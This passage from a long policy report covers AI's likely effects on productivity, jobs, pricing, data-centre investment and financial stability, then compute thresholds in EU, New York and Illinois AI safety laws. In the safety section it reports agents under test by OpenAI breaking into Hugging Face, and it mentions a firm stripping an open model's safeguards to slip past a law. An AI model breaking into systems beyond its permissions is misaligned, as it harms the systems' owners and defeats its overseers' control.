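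Both numbers are open to challenge. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got an effect about ten times as large. The method also counts only savings on existing work, so it leaves out products that nobody could make before. Acemoglu made his estimate before AI agents could do hours of skilled work, so his figure for the share of work affected may already be too low.

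*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) lists several competing estimates and adds one from company executives. The table puts them on a single scale.

| Estimate | What it measures | Forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity, US | At most 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Misch and colleagues | Total factor productivity, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 0.2 points |
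| Executives in four countries | Labour productivity at their own firms | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | A decade of faster growth | 0.7 points |
| Briggs and Kodnani | Labour productivity, US | A decade of faster growth | 1.5 points |

Some of these estimates are closer than they look. Labour productivity includes the effect of giving workers more machines, which total factor productivity leaves out. If firms add capital in proportion to output and workers receive 60% of income, dividing growth in total factor productivity by 0.6 gives growth in labour productivity. Aghion and Bunel's estimate then rises from 0.7 percentage points to about 1.2, close to Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5, while Acemoglu's rises to only about 0.1.

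Korinek and colleagues show which assumptions explain the differences. They model three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, and the cost-share rule almost reproduces their results. In the modest scenario, AI affects 4% of the work people do and makes it 35% more productive, or 0.30 in logarithms. Labour is 60% of costs, so the rule gives 0.04 × 0.6 × 0.30, or about 0.7%.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
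|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in total factor productivity, by the rule | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Gain in total factor productivity, in the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

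GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because higher returns attract investment. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this scenario is of the same order as estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only slightly above Acemoglu's.

The paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, though its views are not necessarily the company's. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that current data can't rule out any of them. Even the extreme scenario does not include a surge in AI-driven science. In their model, faster research adds less than 1% to the stock of ideas by 2030, partly because physical work slows research and partly because the model omits some of the feedback from research to automation. The scenarios therefore suit a world where AI doesn't drive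 its own progress.

Over longer periods, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up gradually. If automation follows its historical pattern, American growth per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060. In the slower case, it makes almost no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people.

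History gives a reason to expect the slower case. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that American incomes have grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the computer arrived. Perhaps the economy needed those inventions just to keep growing at 2%, and AI might be the next invention that sustains that rate. But Trammell and Korinek warn against assuming that growth is always steady, because world growth has accelerated over the past five centuries and the steady rate has held in particular countries in the industrial age.

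### What firms and payrolls show so far

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment. The survey, run with the help of central banks between November 2025 and January 2026, covered nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

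The survey measured productivity as sales per employee. Like profit, this measure can miss gains that competition passes on to customers. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) notes that national accounts may similarly understate AI's contribution when it saves time or improves quality without raising revenue. The survey also predates most of the agents released in 2026.

The same managers expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise output at their firms by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so roughly half of the 1.4% productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. Cuts of that size would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Managers probably know more about their own hiring plans, but their forecasts leave out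 jobs at new firms and any jobs that lower prices create elsewhere.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, suggests that AI might affect juniors first because their jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing.

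The 19% gap does not measure how many of these young people are out of work, because some may have taken jobs in unexposed occupations instead. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and then ten people switch from exposed to unexposed jobs. Exposed occupations now employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, a gap of 18%, although everybody still has a job. Some of the ten may earn less or have wasted their training.

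Other causes could produce such a gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and remote work makes it easier to move a job abroad. In the previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline of 16% after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. The result held when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it.

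Those checks make AI a likely cause of at least part of the gap, but they can't show how AI would have caused it. Some employers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, and they might start again if AI falls short of their expectations. A Danish study that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or employment by 2024, though AI could do much less then than it can now.

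### What a stall or steady progress would do to workers

Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario most resembles a stall, and their substantial one resembles human-paced progress, though they did not base the scenarios on whether AI improves itself. Their extreme scenario shows what could happen if capability and adoption both advanced much faster. *Cognitive* jobs here are those in management, the professions, sales and offices, which employ about 62% of American workers.

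| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
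| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In a stall, the spread of existing AI could still bring large gains. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using AI for 14% of the kinds of work they do, but for only about a tenth of the work within that 14%. If firms eventually used existing AI for all the work within that 14%, productivity would rise by about 2.5% under the cost-share rule, roughly ten times the gain so far. That is close to the gain in the substantial scenario, but it might take decades instead of four years.

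The more serious danger if AI stalls is a slump in investment, which the model leaves out. The $764 billion that Roth expects big American technology companies to invest in 2026 equals about 2.4% of American GDP. If investors lost confidence and that spending halved, demand could fall by up to 1.2% of GDP. The loss within the United States would be smaller because some of the money goes on imported chips. Even so, builders and electricians could lose work as investment fell, while office workers kept their jobs because AI had not improved enough to replace them.

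Under human-paced progress, more people would have to change jobs, but most of the change could happen without mass layoffs. In the model, about 7.5% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each year in normal times and have to look for another. Cognitive employment falls by just over 1% a year in the substantial scenario, so employers could reduce their workforces by not replacing some of the people who leave. This would mainly hurt people looking for jobs, especially the young, which fits the payroll evidence. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by nearly 7% a year. Ordinary departures would barely be enough to achieve that reduction, and people are less likely to quit when jobs are scarce.

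AI's effect on average pay depends on how fast the economy can add chips and data centres. If it can add as many as firms want at an unchanged cost of capital, average pay in the substantial scenario ends up 5.6% higher than without AI. If capital is hard to add, its owners collect more of the gain and average pay ends up 1.6% lower, so a chip shortage could leave workers worse off even as it slows AI down.

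Mediocre AI could be particularly bad for workers. Korinek and colleagues modelled a case where AI is as capable and widely adopted as in their substantial scenario, but mostly replaces people, creates no new tasks for them and relies on scarce capital. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take 84% of the GDP gain. In the extreme scenario, compensating them would take about 9% of GDP and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Governments would have more time to act if AI progress stayed human-paced than in an explosion, but they may also have less money to share out.

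### Which labour policies would fit

*Training* makes most sense in a stall, because people can see which tasks AI does badly and prepare for those. If AI keeps improving, a two-year course may prepare someone for work that AI can do by the time they graduate. Short courses tied to a particular vacancy carry less risk. Training also depends on there being jobs to fill, and the substantial scenario has some, since employment outside cognitive work grows by 4.6%.

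Getting office workers into those jobs may be hard. In normal times, 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside cognitive work, but only 10% of managers and professionals do. Retraining might teach managers a trade such as electrical work, but they may still not want to do it. Studies that Korinek and colleagues cite find that displaced workers earn 10% to 20% less in their new jobs, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

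*Wage insurance* addresses that loss by paying part of the difference between someone's old and new pay, usually for a limited time. It suits human-paced progress, in which most people who lose a job can find another but may earn less. It would also be cheap. If everyone who left cognitive work in the substantial scenario took a 15% pay cut and the insurance covered half of it, the cost would be roughly 0.1% of GDP a year. Its main gap is that people who have never had a job have no old wage to insure. If employers adjust by hiring fewer graduates, wage insurance will miss many of those affected, and governments might do more good by subsidising apprenticeships or first jobs.

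*Broader income support* would be necessary if there were too little work at decent pay, a problem that neither training nor wage insurance can solve. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost around 10% of GDP before any tax to recover it. That is more than AI adds to GDP by 2030 in the substantial scenario, but less than a third of what it adds in the extreme one.

Past experience gives little reason to expect that displaced workers will be helped automatically. When competition from Chinese imports eliminated many jobs in some American regions, the gains to the rest of the country mostly did not reach the people who lost out, as Korinek and colleagues note. They know of no precedent for transfers as large as those the extreme scenario would need. AI has not yet displaced large numbers of workers, so no country has tested how these policies would work if it did.

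Governments may also have to choose policies before they know which of the three scenarios they face, since the scenarios barely differ until after 2027. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits that last longer when jobs are scarce have an advantage here, because they cost little unless job losses occur, and spending on them then rises automatically. A universal payment costs the same whether or not jobs are lost, so the case for designing one now is stronger than the case for starting to pay it.

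## Who gains and who loses when AI is cheap

When competition makes AI cheaper, users keep money that developers would otherwise have collected. The owners of chips, power supplies and cloud services may also gain. Investors who paid for the models and data centres can lose money even if everybody uses AI.

Suppose three people would pay at most $5, $30 and $50 for a month of AI, and serving each of them costs $1. In a commodity market, the price falls to about $1 and all three buy. A single seller that had to charge everyone the same would choose $30, because two sales at $30 earn more than three at $5 or one at $50.

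| | Commodity market (price $1) | Single seller (price $30) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' consumer surplus | $82 | $20 |
| Margin over running costs | $0 | $58 |
| Value lost because somebody goes without | $0 | $4 |

The single seller's pricing leaves users $62 worse off, and the seller gains $58 of that. Nobody gets the other $4, because the first person gives up a service that was worth more than it cost. But the seller can put its $58 towards the next model.

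### What users get

Most people pay nothing for AI tools, so sales figures are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked each of about 1,900 American users whether they would give up every AI tool for a month for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion by July 2026, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

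The gains are very uneven. Half of the users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If those 12% are counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. The total therefore depends heavily on a small group whose valuation the survey couldn't measure. Some may need AI for their work and want far more than $500, while others may have dismissed an offer they knew was hypothetical.

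People also tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 thinks the method overstates the surplus five- to tenfold. Even a tenth of $172 billion would be about $17 billion, slightly more than the $14.2 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give for developers' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025.

That revenue figure is also weak, because it comes from a July 2025 forecast and leaves out sales to businesses, although nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work. Some of the value they reported may come from tools their employers pay for. Anthropic alone took in more than $14.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The finding that users gain more than they pay is fairly safe, but the 12 to 1 ratio is unreliable.

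An earlier estimate by the same team has a similar problem. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) reports that the team put consumer surplus at $97 billion in 2024, against American revenue of about $7 billion. In slides on that work, Collis concludes that about 93% of the gains went to consumers. Yet 44% of users in the 2024 survey would have given up AI for a month for $1.

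The survey asked about losing all AI tools at once, so the answers don't show how much any one developer could charge. A person might want $100 to give up AI but nothing to switch from ChatGPT to Gemini. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools. While users can switch this easily, no developer can charge for the full value of AI, but a company that bought its rivals could charge for much more of it.

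Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology investor and researcher, argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that businesses that use AI also keep part of the gain. He cites a study he co-wrote of 51 successful AI projects. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve its work. Because the study covered only successful projects, an average company should expect less. Competition may later force companies to pass these savings on.

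### What developers and their suppliers get

Companies in a price war have to sell much more to maintain their revenue. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80%, for example, so customers have to use five times as many tokens to keep revenue from the model level, and more than that to keep profits level.

Suppose the old price was $1.00 and the new one is 20 cents. If running costs are 10 cents, the margin falls from 90 cents to 10, and the developer must sell nine times as much to earn the same. At running costs of 15 cents, it must sell 17 times as much. At 20 cents, no increase in sales is enough. Developers avoid this squeeze on margins only if running costs fall along with prices, as Anthropic said they had for Opus 5.5.

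Money that developers lose may go to the owners of whatever is still scarce. Even if models are interchangeable, customers need chips, electricity, useful data and a product that gives them access to the model. How long suppliers of these can charge a premium depends on how hard it is to add supply. High chip prices encourage companies to build more chip factories. A data-centre site with a large grid connection is harder to reproduce, and a hospital's patient records are harder still.

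Controlling distribution is valuable too, but cheap AI can undermine the business that made the distributor rich. Google reaches billions of people through search, but its management admitted in October that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

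### Whether the investment pays back

At the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January they had planned about $640 billion. The table spreads the midpoint, $730 billion, over different lifetimes for the equipment and buildings.

| Average life | Cost per year | Cost per year if investors also want a 10% return |
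|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $243 billion | $294 billion |
| 5 years | $146 billion | $193 billion |
| 7 years | $104 billion | $150 billion |

How long data-centre assets will last is uncertain. In April, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that the largest owners' accounts implied an average lifetime of about seven years, but warned that advanced chips could become obsolete sooner. Buildings last longer than chips, so a five-year average is a reasonable middle case.

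Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, according to Finance.ua and the Israeli news site ynet. Based on their growth rates, the three together took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion on an annual basis, which would just about cover $146 billion a year.

But the $146 billion leaves out electricity, staff and the return to investors, and it covers only one year's spending. If the four companies invested $730 billion every year, the annual cost would reach $730 billion after five years. Bank of America thinks large data-centre owners could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

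Other omissions make the investment look worse than it is. Some of the $730 billion goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Data centres still under construction earn nothing yet, and some of the benefit appears as better advertising or search, not as cloud revenue. But some cloud revenue comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and adding the developers' sales to the cloud companies' sales would count some money twice.

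Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for all this. In the first nine months of 2025, they generated $144 billion more cash from their operations than they invested. In the same period of 2026, the difference was only $1.3 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than they took in. The four companies' market value fell by almost $900 billion as investors reacted to the quarter's results.

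A commodity market for models would not necessarily hurt cloud companies, since cheap models can increase demand for the chips these companies rent out. But cloud companies would lose if the developers that rent from them went bankrupt, or if models became so efficient that customers needed fewer chips despite using more AI.

### What a crash could do

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) estimated that AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The Bank also modelled what would happen if investors lost faith in AI's productivity and profits. In this scenario, American share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, companies everywhere pay more to borrow, and British GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of the fall in GDP, and lower share prices cause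 about a third.

The IMF published a milder scenario in October. In it, disappointing profits or productivity would make AI investment and asset prices fall sharply, cutting output by 1.8% in the United States and 1.1% worldwide by 2028, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). An IMF official said that even this would probably not cause a global recession.

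Neither scenario is a forecast, and both could happen while AI keeps working. Investors could lose their money even as AI use grows, if competition makes AI too cheap to be profitable. A concentrated market would reduce that risk, but investors could still have paid too much.

Debt is making a crash more dangerous. In April, the IMF considered the risks to financial stability "contained" because the biggest spenders had strong balance sheets. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that by November, the Bank of England expected these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank put their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Those commitments include leases and guarantees that don't appear as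 ordinary debt in a company's accounts. Not all of the $4 trillion is borrowed money, and the companies will get data centres in return for much of it, but they may have to pay even if they no longer want the data centres.

The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 also called the financing "circular". Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can report $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for any AI. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

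So far the damage from falling AI shares has been limited. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost over $4 trillion of market value in one week in November and then recovered part of it, but the Bank saw little effect on other markets. British banks had passed tests based on worse economic conditions than those in its July scenario. Those results are less reassuring about investment funds that borrow to buy shares and might have to sell other assets after a loss.

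### Are data centres like railways?

Graylin compares AI with the internet boom. The share price of Cisco, which made internet equipment, rose by 236% in the 14 months to March 2000 and then fell by more than 86%. The internet spread as expected and Cisco's sales later grew, but its shares did not return to their peak until December 2025. Lenders and shareholders also lost money when American railways went bankrupt after 1893, but the track remained and trains kept using it.

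Cisco is a better comparison for Nvidia than for OpenAI, since it sold equipment to the companies that built the networks. Its history mainly shows that investors can be right about a technology and still pay too much for shares. It doesn't show that competition will destroy developers' margins.

Data centres leave behind less of lasting value than railways or fibre-optic networks. Track and cable can last for decades, so later owners can buy them cheaply and wait for demand to grow. But chips bought in 2026 may be of little use by 2032 if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. The buildings and grid connections would keep more of their value.

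Model weights, unlike chips, don't wear out. In a commodity market based on open models, users would keep much of what investors had paid for, even if the developers failed and the chips became scrap. If the developer of a closed model failed, the weights might disappear or go to a rival, and users would then depend on another developer to offer something as good.

### Countries without a frontier developer

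Most countries will buy AI from abroad, so they benefit from low prices. Suppose a country's firms use AI for work that used to cost them $10 billion a year. If a few foreign developers charge $6 billion, the firms save $4 billion. If competition cuts the price to $1 billion, they save $9 billion. Some of the $1 billion they spend also stays in the country if local data centres run open models. The people who did the work must still find other jobs.

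Cheap AI threatens countries that sell such work to foreigners. A country with a large call-centre industry could lose its customers even if it adopts no AI itself. Leicht notes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that AI only has to reach a country's competitors to disrupt its economy.

Leicht is more worried about a concentrated market in which the best models keep a large advantage. When Anthropic first released a Mythos model to selected customers in April, they included no companies or governments outside the United States. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. Such a lead hardly matters in bookkeeping, because a slightly older model can still do the accounts, but it matters in financial trading or cyber-defence, where no fixed level of ability is good enough if an opponent has a better model.

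Leicht expects that building a national AI developer to reduce dependence on foreign ones would backfire. If a government makes its companies buy an inferior domestic model, they become less competitive and may need protection themselves. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to gain some independence, because a country can run them without supporting its own developer. It would still depend on imported chips and on others continuing to release good models, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies may be giving up on open release.

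In 2026, AI influenced countries' economic growth mainly through the building of data centres. The IMF raised its growth forecasts for hardware suppliers such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Since April, the IMF had lowered its forecasts for 47% of economies, including several energy importers outside the AI supply chain, although war and high oil prices were a major cause.

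The hardware suppliers would also suffer first in a slump. They depend on two countries, the United States and China, for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported AI equipment. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that South Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower on the day of the IMF's October forecast, as investors across Asia sold AI shares.

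### Competition rules for clouds and chips

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University argues that policymakers pay too little attention to cloud computing. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market, and also design chips, build models and invest in developers. He says cloud companies have given priority to firms they invested in over other start-ups. His proposed remedies come from the regulation of utilities:

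- **Interoperability** would make it easier for customers to move their work between clouds.
- **Non-discrimination** would require a cloud company to offer rivals the same terms as its own businesses.
- **Structural separation** would stop it from owning businesses that compete with its customers.

American railway companies controlled 90% of the coal market around 1900, and the states and then Congress responded with rules against discriminatory pricing. Cloud providers resemble those railways more than model developers do, because a start-up can't build its own cloud any more easily than a steel mill could build a railway.

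In a concentrated market, these rules could keep independent developers in business by giving them fair access to computing. Separation is the riskiest of these rules because developers rely on cloud companies for investment as well as chips. Forcing those investors out could leave fewer developers. Rules also take years to write, and a company could change its prices and products several times in those years.

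When AI models are a commodity, customers can switch between them, so rules for model prices are unnecessary. But this does not make the cloud market competitive. If three companies own most of the chips, they could charge more for running an open model, even though the model itself is free. There is therefore a good case for requiring interoperability in both markets, which costs less than breaking companies up.

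None of these rules creates more chips. Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of computing, its own developer wants 80 and a start-up wants 40. Without a rule, the start-up gets the remaining 20. If both receive the same share of what they asked for, the start-up gets 33 and the company's own developer 67. That is fairer to the start-up, but demand still exceeds supply. Governments could do more to ease the shortage by speeding up permits for power lines and chip factories, although taxpayers or local residents might bear the costs if demand then collapsed.

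### Taxing profits that have moved or vanished

A government can't directly tax consumer surplus, such as the $172 billion in the survey, because users receive it as a benefit rather than as money. If competition turns developers' profits into consumer surplus, a tax on those profits will raise very little.

| Tax | In a commodity market | In a concentrated market | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
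| *Windfall tax* on profits above a normal return | Raises little from developers, but may reach owners of scarce chips | Could raise a lot once developers make large profits | Moving profits to another country |
| Tax on computing or tokens | Users pay nearly all of it through higher prices | Developers may absorb part of it | Running models abroad or on their own machines |
| General tax on consumption | Raises money when users spend their savings on other things | Also reaches consumer sales by foreign developers | Using free services |

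Windfall taxes suit a concentrated market because they need not raise prices. If a seller makes the most profit by charging $30, that is still its best price after the government takes half the profit. But a seller that expects the tax may invest less in its next model. Timing is also a problem, because a developer can have pricing power while making no profit to tax, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

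Graylin prefers to tax AI use, relying on an argument by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas. When a firm automates jobs, the workers it replaces spend less, but the firm bears only a small part of the lost sales. Firms therefore automate more than is good for them collectively, and a tax on automation would correct this. The argument is weaker if displaced workers soon find other jobs, or if customers spend what they save from lower prices. It also doesn't justify taxing AI that helps people do their jobs.

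A flat tax of 10 cents per million input tokens would double the price of OpenAI's Luna but add only about 1% to that of Anthropic's Fable. Graylin wants a tax that pushes customers towards smaller models, but this one would push them towards larger ones. A tax set as a percentage of the price would raise both prices by the same proportion. Graylin suggests scaling the charge by how much labour the AI displaces, but the tax office would then have to know what each token was for. Governments could more easily tax data centres, which can't move once built, though companies could build the next ones elsewhere.

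A general consumption tax, such as value-added tax, works best when governments are unsure how the market will develop. Companies can usually reclaim the tax on what they buy, so it doesn't discourage them from using AI. If AI makes a $4 loaf of bread cost 40 cents, a 10% tax raises 4 cents on the loaf instead of 40, but shoppers can spend the other $3.60 on something else that the government taxes. Revenue would fall if they saved the money instead. Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, so governments would need to return some of the revenue to poor people.

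### Public computing power

*Public compute* means chips that a government owns or rents for universities, public services and small firms. A $10 billion programme would cost about $2 billion a year over five years, plus electricity and staff. The $10 billion total is a lot for a research budget but only 1.4% of what the four biggest spenders planned to invest in 2026.

In a concentrated market, such a programme could let researchers test models independently and give public services an alternative to the leading developers. It would probably be too small to train a competing frontier model, and trying to do so could use up the whole budget. In a commodity market, the government could run good open models on its own chips, keeping sensitive data under its control. But it could rent the same service cheaply from private companies, so owning the chips would make sense mainly for work that must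 stay within government.

Renting also lets a government avoid buying at the peak of the boom, when it would pay high prices for equipment that may soon be out of date. After a crash, it might get the same computing for much less, and its demand would help replace some of the lost private spending. It would need a plan in advance, because old chips lose value while officials decide what to do with them.

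### When a developer fails

In a commodity market, governments could mostly let developers go bankrupt. Customers would move to another model, and the losses would fall on shareholders, lenders and suppliers. For example, if a developer with computing contracts as large as Anthropic's failed, its cloud suppliers would have to find other customers for a large number of chips.

An AI provider's failure would be less likely in a concentrated market but more disruptive, because hospitals and companies might have no good substitute. That disruption is the best argument for a rescue, but investors take bigger risks when they expect taxpayers to cover the losses.

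If an AI developer fails, governments can protect its service without protecting its owners. An administrator could keep the models running for perhaps six months while customers moved and the company looked for a buyer. Some countries do this when an energy supplier collapses. The law could require large developers to set aside money for this. In a commodity market that requirement would add costs for little benefit, so it makes more sense to apply it only to developers whose customers would struggle to switch.

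The cloud companies that supplied a failed AI developer may be its most likely buyers. They have the chips and would know the business, but selling to them could turn a competitive market into a concentrated one. Competition authorities could prefer another bidder, even at a lower price, or make the buyer license the model to others. Either choice would reduce what creditors recover, and the staff who know how to run the models could leave during a long search for the ideal buyer.

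## Safety and security policy when many actors have capable AI

When no developer can pull far ahead of the others, governments have reason to worry less about one company suddenly building a system nobody can control and more about what many people will do with capable systems. A fraud gang can run the same model as a bank, and a hospital can connect a cheap agent to its records without testing it first.

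Existing AI systems already escape control without improving themselves, so control would still be a problem if progress stalled. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Days later, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

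Suppose each organisation that runs powerful agents has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. With five such organisations, we should expect one accident every 200 years, and inspectors can visit them all. With 5,000, we should expect five accidents a year, mostly at sites inspectors will never see. Each accident may do less damage, though, if other organisations have equally good systems to detect it and repair the damage.

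### Which models the rules cover

The main laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models need the strictest rules. A rough formula for it is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The model's developer must look for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence doesn't remove these duties. General-purpose models below the threshold have lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright.

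Two American states set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect in January 2027. Developers above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same two thresholds. The Illinois act is the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

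| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Can the strict rules reach a model below the compute line? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No, though the law encourages developers to report incidents |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | From 2028, for large developers |
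| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The next table applies the compute lines to three open-weight models, using figures their developers published, and to an imaginary start-up.

| Model | Training operations | EU | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 (Microsoft, 2024) | about 8 × 10²³ | Below the line | Below the line |
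| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10²⁴ | Below the line | Below the line |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | about 4 × 10²⁵ | Above the line | Below the line |
| Start-up with $400 million in revenue | 2 × 10²⁶ | Above the line | Above the line, but with light duties |

The small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions, so low training compute does not guarantee low capability. Microsoft's revenue is far above $500 million, but under the state laws that does not matter if the model is below the compute threshold. Llama is above the European threshold, but Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

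These models are old, and newer ones are more capable for the same amount of computing. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. The thresholds also exclude computing used for inference, so a developer can stay below them and still get better answers by letting its model reason for longer.

The revenue threshold creates a different gap, because a company can build a costly or widely used model while earning less than $500 million. New York's original bill instead covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A start-up can spend that much of its investors' money before it sells anything, and a company that gives its model away may never reach the revenue threshold,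 however many people use the model.

Smaller developers also have little to fear from New York's fines, because the New York State Senate's amending bill applies them only to large developers, even though smaller ones must report incidents too. The maximum fine of $3 million is tiny for a large developer. Anthropic took in that much about every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier version of the law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

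Someone who modifies an open model may fall outside New York's law altogether. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and uses little computing to strip out its safeguards. The model is above the law's computing threshold, because the law counts the original training. But the law defines a developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass that threshold, and the small company meets neither condition.

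Lawmakers know about some of these gaps. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### What Europe can do about the gaps

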